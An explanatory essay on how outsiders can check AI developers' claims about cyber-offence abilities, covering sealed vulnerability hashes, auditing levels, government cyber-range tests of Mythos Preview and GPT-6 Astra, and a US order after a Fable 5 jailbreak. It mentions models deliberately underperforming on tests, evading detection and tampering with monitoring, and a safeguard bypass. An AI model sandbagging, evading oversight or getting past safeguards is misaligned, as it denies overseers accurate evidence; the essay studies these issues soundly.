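If the 128 characters match Monday's hash, this is the document that the developer sealed. If the developer had changed "shows 5" to "shows 6" on Thursday, the hashes would not match. Anyone who wants to test the program first can run it on a file containing only the letters "abc", whose hash begins with b751850b1a57.

The example document is short enough that anyone who suspected a bug in the calculator could hash likely versions of it and see whether any matched. Anthropic's documents are harder to guess because each contains a creation time to the second and an eight-character identifier that Anthropic keeps private until the window closes.

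### What a match does not prove

A matching hash proves that this exact text existed by the time the hash became public and hasn't been altered since. This is useful because a developer that had invented its findings would eventually have to open an embarrassing document or visibly fail to open one. But the hash isn't evidence that the contents are accurate. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in an April footnote that the sealed files "could be empty". Anyone can rule out that case, since the hash of an empty file under the formula they used begins 6b4e0342 and isn't among the 15. But a file of irrelevant text would match its published hash just as well as a real exploit would.

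Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TNXYTAEH* (2026) is the card for a flaw in the free office software LibreOffice. The sealed description records only that a test program stopped with an error and that the type of crash could not be determined from the output. Convincing evidence came from the maintainers' *CVE-2026-8356* (2026), which explains that LibreOffice wrote past the end of two tables when it imported certain files, names the version that fixes this, and credits Anthropic with finding the flaw.

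A matching hash does not establish that a sealed flaw was new, because it would match even if someone else had already found the flaw. VulnCheck counted 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity suggests that some maintainers had fixed the flaws independently, and describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. These findings may still have been new to the model.

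The hash locks in a severity rating but doesn't make it correct. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB*, on a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, Claude and the outside firm both rated the flaw high, while wolfSSL's maintainers rated it low. The maintainers' rating probably deserves more weight because they know how people use their software.

The seal does not establish which model found a flaw, because the sealed document has no field for the model. Most of the cards credit Mythos Preview in text outside the seal, but Anthropic's *ANT-2026-XV1EVAMH* credits the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 with another LibreOffice flaw. Readers have to rely on these labels to know which flaws Mythos Preview found, and Anthropic could correct or change them without affecting the hash.

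The sealed record has no field for the prompt, the number of runs or any help from people, so even a perfect match can't confirm that the model made the discovery alone after a single instruction.

Anthropic (2026) puts only findings it has reported or plans to report in the ledger and prioritises critical and high-severity ones, so the entries are not a representative sample of the candidate flaws the models produced. In November there was about one entry for every five candidates. Opening every sealed document would reveal little about the other candidates, including how many were false alarms.

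### Dates, withdrawals and duplicates

A commitment date is only as reliable as the evidence for when the hash became public. In May, Anthropic wrote on the dashboard that a finding's existence and commitment date "can be proved without revealing its content". By November it had added the caveat that the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

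A hash first published together with its document does not prove when the document was written, and this affects several of the best-documented findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a public security mailing list about the new dashboard the day after Anthropic's 22 May update. Yet Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV*, on another wolfSSL flaw, has a commitment date of 27 March and a reveal date of 21 May. Unless Anthropic had posted the hash somewhere else, outsiders first saw it when they could already read the finding. At least four other cards have the same problem.

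A seal can partly verify a document's age, as with Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0HC68EK6* (2026), a LibreOffice finding with a commitment date of 9 April that Anthropic revealed on 17 August. The ledger was supposed to list every reported finding still inside its window, so the hash should have been public from 22 May. An outsider who saved it then could confirm that the document had existed for almost three months before the reveal. The claim that it existed six weeks earlier, on 9 April, depends on Anthropic's records.

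The dates of the April hashes are easier to verify because the hashes appeared in a widely read post that day. Outsiders can get the same protection for the ledger by saving dated copies. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the dashboard's underlying data with each update, so anyone who saves that hash can detect later changes to the data. Sending each batch of hashes to an independent timestamping service would be better still, because nobody would have to remember to save a copy.

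Anthropic sometimes seals a finding after it has told the maintainer. It reported the LibreOffice crash on 25 April and sealed it on 7 May, according to its own timeline. A document sealed after the report could include things Anthropic learned from the maintainer, though the vague description in this one suggests it doesn't.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, so it can't quietly drop a failure. But it can mark a hash as withdrawn because it has retracted the finding, because the flaw was already known, or because someone edited the details and so produced a new hash. If this happens before the reveal, readers see only the old hash and its commitment date, so they can't tell a false alarm from a corrected typo. An edit also loses the earlier date, since the new hash can only prove that the new text existed when Anthropic published that hash.

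Duplicates have the opposite effect and inflate the count of findings. Two sealed documents may describe the same bug, in which case Anthropic marks one as a duplicate and discloses the bug through the other. In November it found so many duplicates among the flaws it had reported that three of its published totals fell. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows that the number of hashes is a poor measure of the number of distinct flaws.

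For a few revealed findings, the check isn't possible yet. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA* covers a critical wolfSSL flaw that would let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. In its May update, Anthropic presented this as a leading example of what Mythos Preview could exploit. It revealed the finding on 2 June, and the card has a full explanation and a hash. Readers can't yet compare the two because Anthropic is withholding the sealed document, which mentions other findings that are still secret.

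### How often the steps are there

The critics of Mythos wanted reproduction steps, and the sealed documents now have a field for them, but in many cases Anthropic left it empty. Of 12 finding cards, which are not a random sample of the ledger, four list numbered steps. Six of the other eight, including Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC*, carry a notice that the model found the flaw by analysing the code and that it has "not yet been dynamically reproduced", meaning that nobody had triggered the flaw in a running program when the notice was written. The other two refer readers to technical details that don't include the input that triggers the flaw.

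The notice seems to conflict with the dashboard, where Anthropic writes that its outside firms reproduce each issue before confirming it. Perhaps Calif, the firm that handled this finding, reproduced the flaw and Anthropic never updated the notice. Or perhaps Calif judged the flaw from the code alone, which can be enough when the error is as simple as a missing check. Either way, wolfSSL's developers thought the flaw real enough to fix and rated its severity high. An outsider could also confirm it by comparing the old and new code, though that takes more skill than following reproduction steps.

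Eight of these cards come with a sealed document that readers can inspect, but only two of those documents contain reproduction steps. None contains a fingerprint of the proof-of-concept file, so if Anthropic later published the file, nobody could use the sealed document to confirm that it was the original.

Some documents contain very little. The one for the wolfSSL flaw with the 27 March date has an identifier, a creation time, the project's name, a general type of bug, two severity ratings and a null title. The card has several paragraphs of analysis under a label stating that Anthropic sealed it at approval, but that analysis mentions a fix from 3 April and an advisory from 9 April, so somebody must have written or revised it after the commitment date. The hash confirms only that Anthropic had recorded some memory error in wolfSSL.

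The most detailed card is Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXYVE4DZ*, on a flaw in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. Its sealed document includes three reproduction steps, and the card adds a report by the security firm Trail of Bits that gives the exact version to download, the build settings, a test program and the expected error. A competent outsider could follow the report on the old version and see the flaw, which the maintainers have since fixed. The report is outside the seal, but that hardly matters here because anyone who doubts the result can run the test. The card also shows that Trail of Bits raised the severity rating from high to critical after Anthropic had sealed the finding.

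Even with this card, an outsider can repeat only the crash, not the search that found it. Anthropic could extend the method by sealing the model's version, the prompt and a fingerprint of the full run record along with each finding. It could also seal every candidate before reviewers sort them, so that outsiders could count the false alarms as well as the successes once the windows had closed. They would still have to trust that Anthropic had sealed the records as the model produced them.

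## The view that testers with private access can settle a claim

A tester with private access can run an unreleased model or read the developer's records while the details are still too dangerous to publish. Opening a sealed record, by contrast, shows outsiders only what the developer put into it. People who hold this view would accept a claim once a competent tester, independent of the developer, had examined the evidence and confirmed it. Investors already rely on auditors in this way, because auditors see company records that investors never will.

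### The case for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing* is the founding framework of AVERI, an AI auditing institute that launched under Brundage in January 2026.

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, including details of how their safeguards work and which weapon scenarios they tested, and laypeople would find much of it hard to interpret. But Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. They want independent experts to see the confidential evidence under strict security and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on.

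They expect public evidence to reveal less over time. A developer may use its most dangerous models only internally or give them to a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview three months later. As systems become more complex, a system's final answer also reveals less about how the system reached it. And a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, which people who see only its answers would find hard to notice.

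Access alone doesn't make an auditor trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and choose their own measures instead of repeating the company's. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and to require a waiting period before people move between a company and its auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

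Some of the 48 authors work at organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits, so their claim that public evidence isn't enough deserves scrutiny. The Mythos case does support the claim, because readers couldn't tell from Anthropic's public documents how much help the model had.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be a few weeks of testing or years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much to trust an audit.

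| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | A conclusion the auditor might reach | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a little internal information | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between policy and practice; any concealment |
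| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; internal documents; staff interviews | The auditor reran the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in systems that the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
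| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | As above, plus unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit depends heavily on what the company tells the auditor, and its conclusions go out of date quickly. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that is deliberately lying. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-4 was infeasible at the time and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

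An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. The auditor may test a well-protected public model while the company's staff use a riskier one internally, or the company may change a filter a week after the test.

Brundage and colleagues wrote about safety and security claims, but the same access would help with claims about what a model can do. An AAL-1 tester could have tested how well Mythos Preview finds flaws by giving it new ones to find. To check that it had exploited the FreeBSD flaw without help, the tester would have needed access to the records of that run, which is closer to AAL-2. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic cited several outside testers, but none who had read those records or rerun its Firefox test.

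### Rules for testers

In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, released a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independent tests. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it follows each part.

AEF-1 covers access first. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past them. It discloses which versions it had access to, and states publicly if that access was insufficient.

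SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the costs of a test, but to avoid conflicts of interest, it doesn't accept payment that depends on the result. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding. To protect its independence, it chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. It also describes its harness and settings so readers can interpret the scores.

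The rules on sensitive information are the hardest to apply. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication, and they can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable. But a detail can be both confidential and embarrassing, such as a harness that makes a model much more dangerous. SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions, so readers at least know when something important is missing.

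SecureBio has added rules of its own. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares the model's scores on private and shared tasks to check for contamination, as Canada's industry department also recommends. It gives developers only summary scores and bars them from training on its tests. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to prevent its findings from being taken out of context. It publishes corrections if it finds a mistake.

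These rules would answer many of Ottenheimer's complaints about the Mythos system card, which named no outside testers. But SecureBio is describing its own conduct, and its published promise to be independent is hard to check.

### The UK government's tests of Mythos Preview

The strongest outside evidence on Mythos Preview came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

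The other test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview didn't finish "Cooling Tower", a range about industrial systems. AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

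AISI kept its claims narrow. Its staff directed the model to attack and gave it network access. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. By the Wilson method, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. But a single success was enough to show that the model could do it, and AISI's result didn't depend on Anthropic's harness or choice of tasks.

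AISI also collected some of the human evidence that Anthropic lacked. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported how long experts needed for the challenges in a separate set. AISI staff had timed people on more than a third of the challenges and estimated the times for the rest. Mythos Preview solved the six longest challenges, rated at 8 to 12 hours of expert time each, on every attempt. This supports a claim that the model can do self-contained tasks that take an expert a working day, though AISI had few human timings for the longest challenges. It doesn't show that the model surpasses "all but the most skilled humans" at finding flaws in real software.

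### The hardest range

In December, AISI reported on a much harder test of two OpenAI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no planted route to the goal, so the models had to find their own.

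AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the range without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost one more run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

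AISI listed many limits. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the results don't describe the public product. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It was small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

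A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it gave them no login details. This matters most for a claim that the models can break into a company from outside, because they began partway in, and less for claims about what they can do after getting in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

AISI regards the scores as a minimum, noting that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. But Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, warned against overreading the scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as writing that they don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable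 security team.

In AISI's view, the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities. OpenAI reserves this rating for models that, without a person's help, can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy fits the second description fairly well, though it was a single simulated target. It is much weaker evidence that the models can exploit many real-world systems.

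AISI could also confirm whether a person had helped the models, because it set the goal and ran the test. A proof checker or a sealed document can't show this. Readers still have to trust AISI on this point, but they no longer have to trust the developer.

### Other outside evidence for Mythos Preview

Anthropic also pointed to evidence from a security firm, two academic benchmarks and its own partners. After AISI, the most independent of these sources was XBOW, a company that sells security tests of live websites. Anthropic invited XBOW to help assess the model about two months before XBOW published its results on 12 May. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reported that ten experts tried the model in different ways, including on XBOW's own benchmark of open-source applications with known flaws. A model passed only if it demonstrated a working attack within 80 actions. Mythos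 Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

Because people had already found these flaws, the models could have remembered some of them from training, a risk that Ziegler doesn't discuss. The score also doesn't measure how often the model finds new flaws. But XBOW also tried it on current software, and had several new flaws to report by the end of the first week.

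Ziegler published unfavourable results too, which makes the favourable ones more believable. Mythos Preview tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. When asked whether commands were safe to run on a customer's site, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. It also wasn't the best model for the money. In its May update, Anthropic quoted XBOW calling the model a "significant step up" but left out the judgement and cost results, which were in XBOW's own post.

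XBOW had its own commercial interest. Ziegler concluded that a model needs something like XBOW's system to prove which flaws are exploitable, and ended by inviting readers to request a demonstration. This is a reason to be careful with the finding that access to a live website often matters more than access to source code, since XBOW sells live access.

The academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure how well models turn flaws into working attacks, and Mythos Preview came first on both. They are less independent than XBOW's test because Anthropic supported their development, but researchers can run other models on the same tasks, which they can't do with XBOW's internal benchmark.

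Partners' evidence ranks last because Anthropic gave them access to the model and usage credits, and some had invested in the company. Their evidence is still useful, since a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can look for the fixes. Anthropic said this was more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but that comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort Mozilla put into each search.

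Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model's false-alarm rate was better than human testers'. This is directly relevant to Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. However, Cloudflare's systems are private, and Anthropic gave no rate for the model or the human testers. The partners together found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but outsiders can't check that total without a list.

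### What partners were free to say

For the first weeks, confidentiality agreements limited what partners could tell anyone outside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that partners had kept findings inside the programme and passed them to Anthropic. In May, Anthropic revised the terms to let partners share findings with security teams at other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules on disclosing flaws.

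Anthropic said that partners had asked for the agreements and that it adapted them as the programme matured. It also made the change under political pressure. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

The new terms covered flaws and security practices. Neither report specifies whether partners could also publish a poor opinion of the model, or whether the old terms had forbidden it. Confidentiality may therefore have kept criticism out of the early testimony, and a lack of public complaints from partners in April is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

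One complaint emerged on 1 July, five days before Anthropic's report was due, when the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) quoted an unnamed industry figure with access to Project Glasswing who thought that "some of the public statements were exaggerated". He denied that someone could have the model hack into critical systems with just a command, and thought it was simply better at coding tasks than the previous generation. Anthropic replied that the programme provided time for fixes, and pointed to the figures in its May update.

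This source had seen the model in use, but he gave no test results, and readers can't tell who employs him. He also worried that the programme would become an industry-wide standard and put the companies it covered at a disadvantage abroad, so he had a reason to play the danger down. His specific objection is compatible with AISI's April findings, in which the model attacked a weakly defended network after AISI gave it access. His general description is harder to reconcile with them, since completing a 32-step attack involves much more than writing code. One of XBOW's testers also called the model "a lot closer" to one that users could tell to go and find something.

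### Who chooses and pays the tester

Developers usually decide who gets private access, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they also decide what form it takes. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A tester who needs the developer's permission therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even without being paid. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the tests.

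If a developer invites five testers and publishes the two most flattering reports, readers may get the wrong overall impression even if each report is honest. AEF-1's rules on autonomy protect an individual report, but readers would also need a list of everyone who tested the model. A tester who can publish independently, as SecureBio does, makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result.

Law may reduce the developers' control. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. MINT Lab says auditor access is becoming a legal obligation and mentions SB 315, a new Illinois law that AVERI supported.

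Funding is a separate problem, because a company that pays its own auditor can threaten to hire another, and charitable funding is unpredictable. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. This would weaken the link between each company's money and its own results, but the industry would still be paying. Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay for AAL-3 audits. AISI is part of the British government, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models.

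### What a short test can miss

AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. After its April report, AISI received a newer version of the model. The new version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but anyone who took the April report as a limit on Mythos Preview's abilities would have been wrong within weeks.

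The token limit for each attempt also matters. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges and found that performance was still improving at that limit. On its shorter challenges, it limited attempts to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness so that it could compare models over time. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do.

Private testers can settle a developer's claim that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than a claim that it lacks one, because a success in a short test is much more informative than a failure. Even a claim of ability may go beyond what was tested, for example when a reader treats a result on a simulated network as a prediction about real banks.

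### Checking the tester

Readers can't repeat most private tests, since they have neither the model without its safeguards nor, in many cases, the tasks. MINT Lab quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing, of a pilot with AVERI, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Keeping the prompts from the developer makes the test harder to game, but doesn't help readers judge whether the prompts were any good.

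Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would have government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would read the full reports and could inspect the audits themselves. Until such bodies exist, readers have to judge testers by their conduct. It is a good sign, for example, that AISI disclosed an error in its own range that weakened its most striking result.

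Readers can also compare testers who worked separately. Irregular, another private tester, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later watched the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", or AISI's simulation may have been easier than Irregular's toughest targets.

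Their scores for the older GPT-5.6 Sol differ even more. It averaged 94% on Irregular's set of simulated network attacks and never solved Zero Energy, most likely because Irregular's tasks were much easier. A percentage from one private tester is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks. Irregular also tested evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. Astra's large advantage at taking over networks may therefore not extend to avoiding detection, which AISI's range did not test because it had no defenders.

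## The view that a serious warning should be acted on before it is proved

A private test takes weeks to arrange and run, and two good testers may still disagree about how dangerous a model is. A bank that might be attacked in the meantime has to decide what to do without the results. People who hold this view separate what to believe from what to do. Someone can think a warning is probably wrong, and not treat the claim as established, but still take precautions if the danger is great and the precautions are easy.

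### The expected-loss rule

A simple rule covers such decisions. Act when the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting:

p × L > C

Dividing C by L gives the break-even probability, above which acting is worthwhile. L includes only the loss that the precaution can prevent. If the precaution is faster patching, for example, L excludes losses from attacks through flaws that have no patch.

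Suppose a bank and a software company both read Anthropic's April announcement and think there is a 20% chance that Mythos Preview is as big an advance as Anthropic claimed. The bank is deciding whether to install patches faster. The software company would normally spend $100,000 searching its code with Anthropic's public Opus model, and is deciding whether to pay five times as much for the same search with Mythos Preview. The amounts in the table are invented.

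| | Bank: patch faster | Software company: pay the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Benefit if the claim is right | $30 million in avoided losses | $1 million in extra flaws found |
| Expected benefit at 20% | $6 million | $200,000 |
| Break-even probability | 6.7% | 40% |
| Decision | Act | Wait |

The bank and the company agree about the evidence but act differently. The bank's case is stronger than the table shows, because faster patching also stops ordinary attackers. If that benefit is worth $1 million even when the claim is wrong, the break-even probability falls to 3.4%. The company can also wait for more evidence and buy the model later, while the bank can't undo a break-in by patching its systems afterwards.

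The rule is easy to abuse, because L is usually a guess. If someone persuades the bank that it could lose $10 billion, spending $2 million to prevent that loss looks worthwhile even if its probability is only 0.02%, and almost any story would meet that standard. Readers therefore need evidence about the size of the loss as well as its probability, and should ask what else the bank could protect with the money.

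### How developers classify dangerous models

AI developers apply similar reasoning to their own models. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. High is the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. The biological evidence was mixed. OpenAI gave indicative thresholds for seven tests, and the best reported GPT-5.6 score was above the threshold on three and below it on four. One of the three was above only because OpenAI counted the model's refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating it. A developer that only has to justify extra safeguards can assume the higher risk when the evidence is uncertain.

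The claim that GPT-5.6 is below Critical needs stronger evidence, because a mistake would leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards. OpenAI gave Sol a large computing budget and set it to attack real, well-defended software, including browsers. In campaigns lasting several days, Sol found plausible memory flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence against a Critical rating. It did not run the same test on Terra and Luna, reasoning that they were weaker than Sol on easier tests. AISI later found that Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, which fits OpenAI's conclusion.

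Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon requires the least evidence. The safety report, which thezvi quotes, states that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds, which concern help with high-impact cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight. "Unmitigated" means without Google's safeguards, and a model can approach a threshold without reaching it. Google could honestly write this even if its tests had only failed to show that Argon was safely below the line. Poor tests would make the statement easier to justify, so it would be a mistake to quote it as evidence that Argon can do any of these things.

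Precautions also have drawbacks for users. OpenAI said that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, but acknowledged that they interfere with some harmless work.

### What financial regulators did

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the possible risks and were taking precautions. Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with US officials beforehand, but outsiders had not had time to check its public claims.

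Regulators elsewhere were unsure. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic "may have found a way" to break cyber defences wide open, and he wanted regulators to understand the model quickly, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Three days later Lord (2026), reporting for The Canadian Press, quoted the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, as saying that nobody yet knew the full implications, but that firms and regulators had to grapple with them. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that Bailey chairs, was by then collecting information from its members.

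Most of what regulators then asked for would be sensible even if Anthropic had exaggerated. APRA, which supervises Australia's banks and insurers, told them in April to install patches promptly and strengthen their defences. In May Britain's FCA, with the Bank of England and the Treasury, asked financial firms to fix more flaws and fix them faster, keep track of their suppliers' software, and prepare to recover from attacks. They added that these were not new expectations. These precautions have a low C, and some of their benefit doesn't depend on p.

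The British statement was less careful to separate belief from established fact. It described current frontier models as "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and gave no source. AISI had by then shown something narrower, that Mythos Preview could solve self-contained tasks that take experts a working day. In a letter dated 28 August, Bailey still wrote that frontier AI "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

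Regulators' urgency is poor evidence that a claim is true. The April meeting was a response to Anthropic's warning, so treating it as confirmation would count the same warning twice, unless the officials had evidence of their own.

### Whether waiting is safe

Some critics of Mythos advised companies to defer decisions until Anthropic supplied proof. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* argues against waiting. In it, David Mussington, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that organisations wrongly compare adopting AI with a stable world in which waiting does no harm. Hackers linked to China have already got into American infrastructure and phone networks, and attacks continue while organisations carry out procurement reviews. An organisation that puts off using AI falls further behind its attackers, doesn't train staff who can spot the tools' mistakes, and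 has no say in standards that others are writing now.

Mussington's alternative is "governed adoption", which means using AI sooner but with a person's approval for important outputs, a record of where each claim came from, and logs that an independent auditor can check. This supports the bank's decision in the example better than the software company's, because the company could gain experience with a cheaper public model and leave the premium one until later. Mussington also assumes that Mythos Preview marked a new threshold in cyber capability, so the paper can't help a reader decide whether it did. Mussington mainly argues against waiting indefinitely, but Ottenheimer advised waiting only until 6 July, and a three-month delay does a buyer much less harm than it might do a bank with unpatched systems.

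### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the US government acted on a danger without publishing its evidence, and Anthropic was the one asking for proof.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models, according to Fortune (2026). The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

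The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported Sacks's view that a way of unlocking a cyberweapon is serious by definition. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without describing the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company.

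They also disagree about the danger. Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But NewsTimes (2026) reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

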